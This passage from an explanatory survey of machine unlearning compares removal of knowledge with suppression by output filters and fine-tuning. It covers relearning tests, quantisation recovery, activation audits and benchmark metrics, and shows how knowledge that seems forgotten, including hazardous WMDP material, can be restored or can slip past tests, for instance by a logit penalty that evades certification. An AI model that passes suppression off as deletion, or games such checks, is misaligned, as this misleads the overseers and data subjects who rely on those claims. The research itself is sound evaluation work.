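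They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to label a training set of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. The remaining training data has several circles but fewer stars. After untraining, the model still labels the two circles correctly, because the remaining circles are enough to learn from, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning the behaviour "being a circle or a star", it gets all circles and stars wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still labels the other shapes correctly. The illustration assumes that a model that never trained on circles or stars would fail on them.

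Untraining can therefore leave a model unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which works like cross-influence but measures an example's effect on the model's answer for that same example. If the model labels a circle correctly in 99% of training runs that include it and in 98% of those that don't, the score is 0.01, and there is almost nothing to untrain. A photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair has a high score, because a model would be unlikely to give that label unless it had trained on that photograph.

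Unlearning in the wider sense is harder to specify. The developer may be unable to find every example in F_full, and F alone doesn't determine the concept. If F contains two circles and a star, the concept could be circles and stars, or all shapes. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because these may come from so many kinds of examples that no subset is the natural one to remove.

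A filter satisfies neither definition, since both compare the model itself with a retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues set aside the question of whether knowledge is deleted or suppressed, but a filter can be as narrow or as wide as the goals they describe. A string filter for Susan's number covers a single item, while a classifier trained on a few hundred examples to block instructions for making explosives covers a whole concept. Their distinction is about scope, which is independent of whether a method removes or suppresses knowledge, so a full description of a method needs to state both.

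### "Unlearning" as an umbrella term

These proposals also use "unlearning" in incompatible ways. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for roughly what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". If both usages caught on, a report that a model had "unlearned" ten documents could mean that the developer had removed either the effect of those documents or all of the model's knowledge of their subject.

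One option is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" for removing the influence of training examples and "behaviour unlearning" for controlling what a system does. An output filter would then be a form of behaviour unlearning. This is practical because hundreds of papers already use the word loosely and nobody will rename them.

Yoon and colleagues call this "a reasonable compromise", provided that researchers use the qualifiers consistently and tie each one to a stated guarantee and baseline. They would also keep "machine unlearning" and "data unlearning" reserved for claims about similarity to a retrained model, and would require researchers who control outputs to say so and test for that. They worry about researchers who promise to delete data and then report success because the model's replies no longer overlap with the forgotten answers,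 which would also be true of a system that refused every question.

Under these conditions, a filter could count as "behaviour unlearning" but never as "machine unlearning", so Yoon and colleagues concede little more than the use of the word "unlearning" with a qualifier. They keep their main demand, that a claim of deletion must be tested against retraining.

Triantafillou and colleagues reject a similar pair of terms, "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". In both cases the developer starts from a set of examples, and the researchers find it unclear whether the qualifier refers to the method's input or to its result. For example, it is unclear whether a method that takes in ten examples and rightly leaves the model unchanged has performed data unlearning. "Behaviour unlearning" has a different ambiguity, since it could describe a model that has lost an ability or a system whose filter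 hides an ability the model still has.

"Removal" and "suppression" avoid that ambiguity if people use them to describe results rather than intentions. The umbrella term does little harm in a research paper that defines it early. It is riskier when a company tells a customer or a regulator that its system has "unlearned" something, because most people would take this to mean that the information is gone. A company that has only added a filter can accurately say that its system suppresses the information.

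## Whether changing the weights removes more than a filter does

Although fine-tuning changes the weights, it can work much as a filter does, by blocking an answer while leaving in place whatever produced it. How much fine-tuning removes depends on the method, its settings and, perhaps most of all, when the model learned the facts.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

When a model trains on a text y that follows x, the training algorithm computes the loss,

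L = −log P_θ(y | x)

which is close to zero if the model gave the text a high probability. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that lowers L. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

The loss has no maximum, so gradient ascent has no natural end point, and its push gets stronger as training goes on. By the softmax formula, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, so the method pushes hardest against tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. This can ruin the model's other answers. *ReLearn* (2025) gives the example of a badly unlearned model that might reply "at at" when asked how fans can contact an invented author.

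With the usual second objective on the retain set, the total loss is −L(forget) + αL(retain), where α weights the retain loss. Researchers call this version gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting part itself. Let r be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that controls how soon the push fades. This loss can't fall below zero. Its push is the same as gradient ascent's, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier, which means that the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, once the answer has become 100 times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02 and the method has nearly stopped. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*,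 use this loss because it lowers an answer's probability without driving the logarithm to minus infinity.

### Why the knowledge can survive

Both methods evaluate the weights only by the probability of the answer, which can usually be lowered in many ways. Suppose a tiny model stores two numbers, 7 and 4, and multiplies each by a shared weight, b = 1, before it outputs them. A developer uses gradient steps to lower both outputs. Changing a stored number by one unit changes the total output by 1, while changing b by one unit changes it by 11. A step of size 0.08 therefore lowers b from 1 to 0.12 but lowers the stored numbers only to 6.92 and 3.92. The outputs drop to about 0.8 and 0.5, although the model still stores both numbers almost unchanged.

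Now someone retrains the model in small steps on the first number alone, until it outputs 7 again. Nearly all of the change is in b, which returns to about 1. The second output also recovers, to 3.9, although the retraining never used the second number.

The weight b is part of the model, but it acts as a filter. A language model is far more complicated and may not behave this way. However, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning disables a shared mechanism for retrieving facts rather than removing the individual facts.

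Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found one such route in the wording of the answers. They made Llama-2-7b unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU, then studied the questions that ask for an author's full name, whose answers all follow the pattern "The full name of the author is …". They measured the average loss separately on the words of the pattern and on the names. As unlearning went on, the loss rose faster on the pattern than on the names, so the training had mostly suppressed the phrasing.

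Unlearning can hide information by making only the opening words of an answer less probable. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives the words "Susan's phone number is" a probability of 0.9, and gives the right number a probability of 0.9 once it has written them. If unlearning reduces the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole answer becomes 9,000 times less probable. But if the model does write those opening words, it is still as likely as before to give the right number.

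The researchers then trained the unlearned models further on either of two sets of texts. The first set gave other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces, and included their names. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same pattern as the forgotten answers. In models unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the second set brought back the forgotten names after a few steps, while training on the first brought back none even after many. The second set did not contain those names, so they must have come from the weights.

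Paraphrasing the questions in the forget set before unlearning helped a great deal. The model lost the pattern and the names to about the same degree, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names returned. Its average score on the retain set was also higher, at 0.31 rather than 0.16, though neither score is good.

### Training on some facts and checking others

The best-known test of whether knowledge survives in the weights comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

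I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true date had been 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that don't imply one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both groups. A tester then trains the model on T and checks whether its accuracy on V rises. In the example of the two stored numbers, T is the 7 and V is the 4.

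Most of their experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned three of the four sets of facts in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used 628 facts for T and 157 for V. They tried unlearning by gradient difference, RMU (which distorts the model's activations on the target material) and training on wrong answers. They considered only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

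For all three methods and all three sets of pretraining facts, the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the extra training was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets 25%. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have regained 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

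The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The ratio remained high for RMU but was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model could recall nearly every birth year, a model that had never learned any would score about 32% on this measure, so these two methods seem to have removed almost all of the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove, though they tested only one such dataset.

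This matters for much of the research on unlearning, since TOFU also uses facts that researchers add by fine-tuning. A method that removes facts about TOFU's invented authors may only suppress what the model learned in pretraining. The content that developers most want to remove, such as knowledge useful for weapons, usually comes from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then ran unlearning on only the second half, which could not change the layers where the facts were. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, and extra training on T soon raised it to 83%.

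### Can a relearning test prove removal?

If a model improves on V after training on T, it may have kept the facts, or it may have worked them out from T. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* using Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so couldn't have learned about TOFU's invented authors. After training on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them, the model did significantly better on other TOFU questions it hadn't seen. It must have picked up some regularity in the dataset. A tester who gave the same training to an unlearned model could mistake this improvement for the return of forgotten facts.

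The solution is to give the same extra training to a control model that lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this for the birthdays, and a model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V. For facts from pretraining, the proper control would be a model pretrained without them, which takes a lot of compute. Song and colleagues used TOFU, where retraining a model without the facts takes little compute, and gave the retrained model exactly the same extra training as each unlearned model. They count an answer as evidence of surviving knowledge only to the extent that it returns more often in the unlearned model than in the retrained one.

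Some recoveries are hard to explain as new learning, even without a control. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the forget set then raised it to 62.4%, though five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

Irrelevant text can have a similar effect. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that forgotten answers partly return even when the extra training text has little to do with them, and that more relevant text brings back more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues object that the more relevant sets were often larger, so the models had trained on them for longer. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps, most of the difference disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, "lorem ipsum" filler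 worked about as well as text about Harry Potter. The score measures how much the wording overlaps with the original model's answers, so part of the recovery may be sentence patterns rather than facts. But lorem ipsum contains no information about Harry Potter, so whatever came back was already in the weights.

A relearning test can therefore prove that knowledge remained, provided that the extra training doesn't reveal the tested facts and that a suitable control doesn't improve as much. It can't prove that the knowledge was removed, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a model might suppress each fact in a different part of the network, in which case training on T wouldn't help it recover V. Feng and colleagues also found that models usually needed fewer examples to recover when the extra training had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who used a different format might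 wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Failure to recover knowledge is good evidence of removal only after several serious attempts.

The test also works badly for skills. To test whether a model has lost the ability to write code, the tester would need to train it on parts of coding that contain no information about the rest, and such parts are hard to find.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

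Rounding the weights can bring knowledge back without any training. People who run a model on modest hardware often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning changed a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both round to 0.4, so the rounded weight is the same as if the unlearning had never happened.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured how much knowledge models retain after unlearning, both before and after their weights are rounded to 4 bits. When the unlearning method included some protection for the models' other abilities, they retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding and 83% after. The paper attributes this to unlearning changing the weights so little that rounding erases the changes.

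The objection to relearning tests doesn't apply to this result, because rounding gives the model no new text to learn from. Rounding also doesn't require anyone to attack the model. Gradient ascent without protection for the retain set seemed to survive rounding, but only because the model had become useless. Developers who want to keep a model useful have a reason to change its weights as little as possible, and rounding undoes small changes.

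### Audits of the model's internals

Researchers have also looked for traces of forgotten data in a model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train two simple classifiers to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, one from the original model's activations and the other from the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. They use the classifiers' performance to estimate the information that both models share, which the researchers call residual knowledge. This information can be at most one bit, because the classifiers answer a yes-or-no question.

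On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in the retrained model. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen gave similar results. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to restore by fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71.

The audit detects whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model still knows the facts in it. A model has to recognise questions about Susan in order to decline them, so it could fail this audit even if it had lost her number. A model can also pass while keeping the facts. Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers find little in the activations of models treated with RMU, although other researchers have extracted the knowledge. RMU did best in the audit by Goel and colleagues, but most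 of the accuracy it had removed on pretraining facts came back in Deeb and Roger's test. The kind of fact may explain part of the difference, since models learn about TOFU's fictional authors in fine-tuning.

Song and colleagues carried out a much larger audit, of 398 models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors by one of eight methods. They asked questions that point to a forgotten author without naming the person and kept the cases in which the model did not give the name. They then translated the activations in its middle and later layers into words, using a linear approximation of the layers still to come, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten. Let A be the share of questions for which it was. The score is

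(A(unlearned) − A(retrained)) / (A(original) − A(retrained))

so 0 means no more internal access to the name than in the retrained model, and 1 means as much as in the original.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the retrained model. An unchanged model behind a filter would score 1. The median score was also 1 for models trained in the ordinary way to answer "I don't know", which suggests that this kind of fine-tuning removes no more than a filter does. NPO had a median of 0, the best of the eight methods.

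Models produced by the same method also differed widely. Song and colleagues selected the two pairs in the table with a second audit, which estimates how deep the deletion goes by copying activations between models. The last column gives the share of answers about forgotten authors that returned after extra training on other forgotten authors.

| Model | Internal access to names | Answers that returned |
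|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, deep deletion | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0% |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 69.5% |

So we can't tell from a method's name whether it removed anything. The deep version of gradient difference was also more useful on other questions than its counterpart, so a broken model can't explain why its answers did not return. Song and colleagues don't report how useful the RMU model was on other questions.

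These audits are limited evidence about any one person's data. Across the models, more internal access was associated with faster recovery (a correlation of −0.70 with the number of training steps needed). But the audit did not predict which individual facts would return any better than guessing (it scored 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing). Among the models that looked most successful from the outside, the link between internal access and how much returned was also weaker, at 0.18.

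Training a model to pass the audit doesn't ensure that it forgets more. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for internal access to the unlearning objective, the audit score improved from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better), but the share of answers that returned rose from 28% to 39%, which means the model had forgotten less.

### Methods that may go deeper

Perhaps ordinary unlearning just stops too early. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied the models that lie on a straight line between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

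θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t goes from 0 to 1, the model first stops reproducing the forgotten text word for word, and only later loses the ability to answer questions about it. Cheng and Amiri call this "first suppress, then unlearn". The line is a geometric construction, not the path the weights took during training, so it doesn't show that training for longer would take a model from the first stage to the second. Deeb and Roger have evidence that it wouldn't. They made RMU so strong that it destroyed knowledge the model was meant to keep, with accuracy on the retain set falling to 25%, but extra training still brought back most of the forgotten years.

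Chen and colleagues instead separate losing a fact from declining to answer, which most methods train together. One part of their objective applies the NPO loss only to the tokens that carry the fact. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it acts on "Jasper Norwood" and leaves the sentence pattern alone, which should avoid the problem of suppressed phrasing. Another part trains the model to say that it lacks the information, using as a teacher a frozen copy of the original model that is instructed to behave as if it didn't know. The method blocks the forbidden name from the teacher's outputs.

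The tests used models that handle both images and text, with photographs and biographies of invented people. In a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people (the forget set) fell from 49% to 1.7%, and accuracy on a separate test set fell from 49% to 7.5%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 62% to 5% on the forget set but only from 61% to 40% on the test set, so the forgetting didn't extend very far beyond the training questions in the larger model.

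The lowest scores are also suspicious. Chen and colleagues themselves say that a model shouldn't rank the right answer last, since anyone could then find it by reversing the ranking. A model that had lost the answers but had to choose an option would pick the right one by chance far more often than 1.7% of the time. If the tested model had to choose, it was probably still using retained information to avoid the right option. If it could decline to answer, the score may reflect only its refusals. In either case, a relearning test would give better evidence of removal than these scores do.

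The strongest evidence for removal comes from models that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The result also gives relearning tests a benchmark, because it shows how slowly a model learns this material when it starts without it. But these models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues would expect.

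Filtering the training data doesn't help a developer whose model has already trained on Susan's number. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for a method that works after training. They first trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that never had. Even with this ideal teacher, a little further training brought the old abilities back, so a model can behave like a retrained one while its weights still hold what it learned before. They then trained a new network, with random starting weights, on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network learned that model's behaviour without its hidden abilities, because it had no old weights to preserve them.

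Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled by noise. More noise makes the forgetting more robust but requires more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the forgetting was as hard to reverse as in a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method took 60–80% of the computation that retraining would. Those figures come from small models trained on simple language and arithmetic tasks. For a frontier model, 60% of the cost of retraining would still be far more than most developers would pay to honour a single request.

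## Whether tests on outputs can tell removal from suppression

Relearning tests and audits of activations require access to the model's weights. Most studies of unlearning instead score the text a model generates or the probabilities it assigns to prewritten answers. An output filter changes the text users see but doesn't change the model's probabilities, so its score depends heavily on which method the tester uses.

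### Word overlap and question accuracy

The most common score is ROUGE, which measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with the true answer. The version most used here, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the true answer. Testers usually treat a lower score on the forget set as better.

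*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives this ten-word example of an answer about one of its invented authors: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Suppose four systems reply to the question as follows.

| System | Reply | Overlap | Distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | The true answer, word for word | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Retrained model | "Carmen Montenegro is known for science fiction" | 0.3 | 0 |
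| Fine-tuned model | "Historical fiction" | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Output filter | "I can't help with that" | 0 | 0.3 |

If a lower overlap score is better, the filter ranks first and the retrained model, which doesn't know the answer, ranks third. Ranking by distance from the retrained model fixes this, but it puts the fine-tuned model ahead of the filter, even though the fine-tuned model gives the secret away in two words and the filter gives away nothing. This happens because overlap measures wording, and a short reply can disclose the whole secret.

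Both problems occur in practice. Llama-2-7b scored 0.364 on TOFU before it had learned about any of the authors, and 0.985 after *TOFU*'s fine-tuning. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), a model retrained without a tenth of the authors scored 0.40 on the questions about them, so a score near zero suggests that a system differs from the retrained model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the opposite case, which it calls "spurious unlearning". Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduced the overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the private detail.

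Measuring accuracy on multiple-choice questions avoids the problem with wording. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions, and *TULIP* (2026), like most work on the benchmark, treats accuracy near 25%, the score expected from guessing, as a sign of success. But a filter that refuses every question could score 0% or 25%, depending on whether the tester counts a refusal as a wrong answer or as a guess, and neither score is evidence about the model behind the filter.

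Accuracy also depends on whether the tester asks with pictures or text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning methods to models that handle both. The targets were real people, landmarks and other concepts, and the models were then tested on new examples. After RMU, the method that distorts activations, one model's accuracy on picture questions fell from 75% to 4.5%, but its accuracy on text questions about the same concepts fell only from 80% to 74%. A tester who used only pictures would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

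### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues wanted to catch a model that no longer writes the true answer but still favours it. They therefore compare the probabilities that the model gives to true and false answers. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the true answer, and let each a be a false answer in the same style, such as one that makes Montenegro a romance writer. The truth ratio is

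R = [average over false answers of P(a | q)^(1/|a|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. If the adjusted probability is 0.8 for the true answer and averages 0.4 for the false ones, R is 0.5.

An ignorant model doesn't necessarily have a ratio of 1, which would mean no preference either way. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) found that the retrained model's ratios are often more extreme. A model that has never seen Montenegro's name can still strongly favor one answer about what she writes, whether or not that answer is right.

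For this reason TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The tester computes R for every question in the forget set under both models and finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value of this comparison (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) is the forget quality. Block and Shakkottai give the approximation

p ≈ 2 exp(−n D²)

where n is the number of questions. Suppose D is 0.2. With two authors and 40 questions, p is about 0.40, and the test finds no significant difference. With 20 authors and 400 questions, p is about 0.0000002, although the gap is the same size. A high forget quality on a small forget set is therefore weak evidence that two models match.

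An output filter doesn't improve the score if the tester reads answer probabilities from the model behind it, because the filter doesn't change them. Thaker and colleagues tried scoring the whole system instead. Their keyword filter blocks any text containing a forgotten author's name. Most of the paraphrased true answers contain the name, so the system gives them a probability of zero, and calculating the truth ratio requires dividing by zero.

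The truth ratio measures which of several answers a model is more likely to give, so it works only if the model could give any of them. A keyword filter blocks the false answer "Montenegro writes romance" as well as the true one, so the test can't show which the underlying model favors. Thaker and colleagues suggest having the system choose between a true and a false answer instead. They accept that their filters would fail TOFU's comparison with the retrained model, but reply that an ordinary user never has both models to compare. They also argue that researchers who think fine-tuning is better than filtering need metrics based on the weights, since output scores do little to distinguish the two methods.

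### Membership inference and the four main benchmarks

A membership inference test tries to tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark built from news articles and books, uses it to measure what it calls privacy leakage. Let u be the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random text it never trained on. The leakage is

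100 × (u(unlearned) − u(retrained)) / u(retrained)

Before unlearning, nearly all the forget set looks familiar to the model, so u is close to 0 and the leakage is close to −100. The leakage is 0 when u is the same for the unlearned and retrained models. If u is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.76 for the unlearned one, the leakage is +52, which means the forget set now looks less familiar to the unlearned model than text it was not trained on.

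The model behind an output filter would still score about −100. An outsider who receives only finished text couldn't run the test in this form, because it requires access to the losses.

Yoon and colleagues sort the four best-known benchmarks by whether they compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
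| TOFU | Invented authors | Yes, through forget quality |
| MUSE | News articles and books | For privacy leakage, but not for word overlap |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | No |

RWKU tests models with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, membership inference and prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge, and WMDP as a test of whether a model has lost a capability in practice. MUSE is a mixture, because a lower score on its overlap measures simply counts as better, as it did for GUARD's result on the BBC articles. Even TOFU offers no protection against mistaking suppression for removal if researchers leave out the retrained model and only check whether the old answers reappear, as some later studies have done.

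### When the reference answers mislead

A comparison with a retrained model is not enough if it covers only a few prepared answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget two TOFU authors by using gradient ascent. Forget quality, measured on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still gave, word for word, the answer that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. TOFU scores a paraphrase of each true answer, and the unlearning had made the paraphrases less probable while leaving the original sentences intact. Scoring the original sentences instead lowered forget quality to −31.05.

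Their own metric, FADE, has no prepared answers. It draws answers from both models, 100 per question, and checks how probable each model finds the other's:

FADE = E_r[ln(p_r(x) / p_u(x))] + E_u[ln(p_u(x) / p_r(x))]

Here p_r and p_u are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models, and E_r and E_u are averages over answers x drawn from the retrained and unlearned models, respectively. FADE is 0 when the models agree exactly. If there are only two possible answers, and the retrained model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, FADE is 0.88. A filter that always refuses gives every ordinary answer a probability of zero, so its FADE is infinite if the retrained model ever gives an ordinary answer.

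None of the five fine-tuning methods in the TOFU experiments produced a model as close to the retrained model as two retrained models are to each other. Gradient ascent moved the model further away as unlearning went on. When asked about the profession of one forgotten author's father, a retrained model gave the answer "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%. Two more retrained models, which differed only in their random seeds, gave it about 6% and 0.2%. After NPO, the probability was about one in a hundred billion, and the model's output was mostly gibberish.

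Image generators showed the same pattern. Researchers usually test whether a generator has unlearned an artist's style by running a classifier on its pictures to detect the style. The table gives results for Monet. The retrained model's FADE is its distance from a second retrained model.

| Model | Pictures the classifier doesn't label Monet | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.4 |
| Retrained | 100% | 0.27 |
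| ESD | 100% | 180.9 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 |

ESD scores perfectly on the classifier's test, but FADE places it more than twice as far from the retrained model as the unaltered generator. FADE for images relies on an approximation, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but the images support the finding. When prompted for an artist it was not trained on, a retrained model consistently produces images in some other recognisable style, whereas the unlearned models produce images in no particular style.

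### Going past the retrained model

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) explains why this happens so often. Gradient ascent has no natural end point, and NPO's updates weaken but don't necessarily stop at the retrained model's level. How far both methods go depends on how long and how hard the developer trains. When a small Llama model was trained to forget ten TOFU authors, raising the learning rate moved NPO's privacy leakage from −100 to +52. Five of the six methods tested reached or passed the retrained model within the range of settings.

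Combined scores can make this worse. On one popular score for TOFU, which averages forgetting with general usefulness, the retrained model scored 0.641, while a weighted form of gradient ascent scored 0.692, with a privacy leakage of +54. A developer who chose settings by this score would move away from the retrained model.

Luong and Chen's alternative is designed to approximate the retrained model directly. It moves the weights part way back to what they were before fine-tuning, then briefly retrains on the retain set to recover what the model should keep. If outputs changed in proportion to the weights and the retraining ran to completion, going halfway back would take the model halfway to the retrained one, and doubling the change would take it the rest of the way. Real networks aren't so simple, so the method uses the result only to adjust the model's predictions on the forget set, and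 repeats the process several times. Luong and Chen report that it came 3.7 times closer to the retrained model on average than the next-best method. But it needs the weights from before fine-tuning, so it can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made a broader comparison of restoring methods with gradient ascent and NPO. They taught small open models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained a matching reference model on the second set alone. Restoring methods either train a model to return to its earlier predictions on the forget set, or subtract the weight change produced by training on the forget set alone. These methods ended at a distance of about 2 to 4 from the reference model, compared with 5 to 7 for gradient ascent and NPO. On the TOFU benchmark, the distances were about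 0.1 for the restoring methods and 0.7 to 1.2 for the other two.

Yang and Yeung measured those distances on the phrasings used in training, so the figures don't settle the matter in favour of restoration. When they tested new paraphrases, the models that had seemed close enough to the reference had an average loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them. The facts were still in the models, and training had only suppressed them in familiar wording. This was true of the method that restores earlier predictions as well as of gradient ascent and NPO. Editing the weights directly made forgetting more consistent across phrasings but did more damage to the facts that were meant to be kept.

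### How forgetting too much gives the data away

If a model avoids an answer more strongly than a model that never learned it would, its outputs still reveal information about that answer. Suppose a model has learned only that Susan's number begins with 555-123. It gives each of the 10,000 possible endings about the same probability. If unlearning has instead pushed the right ending down to one in a billion, anyone who can read the model's probabilities can find it by checking all 10,000 endings and picking the least likely one.

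Often the only information leaked is that the data were once in the training set. Cho and colleagues point out that if a generator produces normal images for every artist except Van Gogh, users can tell that somebody made it forget Van Gogh. They call this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. For a person whose presence in a dataset is itself sensitive, such as a patient in a clinic's records, that presence may be the fact that needs protection.

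Filters can also reveal what they hide, in a cruder way. People noticed which names ChatGPT blocked because its replies stopped when they reached those names. If a string filter blocked Susan's number, someone could even confirm the number by asking the chatbot to repeat a list of numbers and seeing which one it won't print. A test that rewards ever lower scores on the forget set can therefore favour systems that expose more, so both negative and positive privacy leakage should count as failures.

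### Certifying unlearning without a retrained model

Yang and Yeung examined whether a tester can work without a retrained model, which is rarely available. They used 45 combinations of model and random seed, and ran every test they proposed on the reference model, because a test that rejects true retraining is useless.

The first test set fixed limits on the damage to other knowledge, and the reference model passed in only 1 of the 45 cases. A second, better test compares the model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar invented facts it was never trained on. If the loss on the forgotten facts is significantly lower, the model still retains them. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model in 44.

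Yang and Yeung then tried to evade the test with two systems that resemble guardrails. One sends any question that names a forgotten subject to an older model that never learned about it, and everything else to the original. The test detected this system in 35 cases because the two models treat unfamiliar facts slightly differently. The other system subtracts 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers and changes nothing else. In 12 of the 45 cases, it passed every test that relies on running the model without further training, although all the knowledge was intact. The penalty was the same in every case, so adjusting it to each model would presumably let the system pass more often. Yang and Yeung conclude that detecting such a system requires a relearning test or access to its internals.

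Only 38 of 820 unlearned models passed a stricter version of the test, and 29 of those were from the Qwen family, whose retrained models differ most from one another. More models fall within the tolerance when retraining results vary widely.

Yang and Yeung prove a limit that better statistics can't remove. Under certain assumptions, a tester without the retrained model can reliably choose an adequate model only if the available measurements determine how much of the forgotten information the retrained model could still infer. Suppose two cases give identical measurements, but only in the first does the forgotten fact follow from the remaining data, as Ron and Ginny's relationship follows from their having the same father. The retrained model could infer the fact only in the first case, but any rule based on the measurements must choose the same model in both, so it will be wrong in one.

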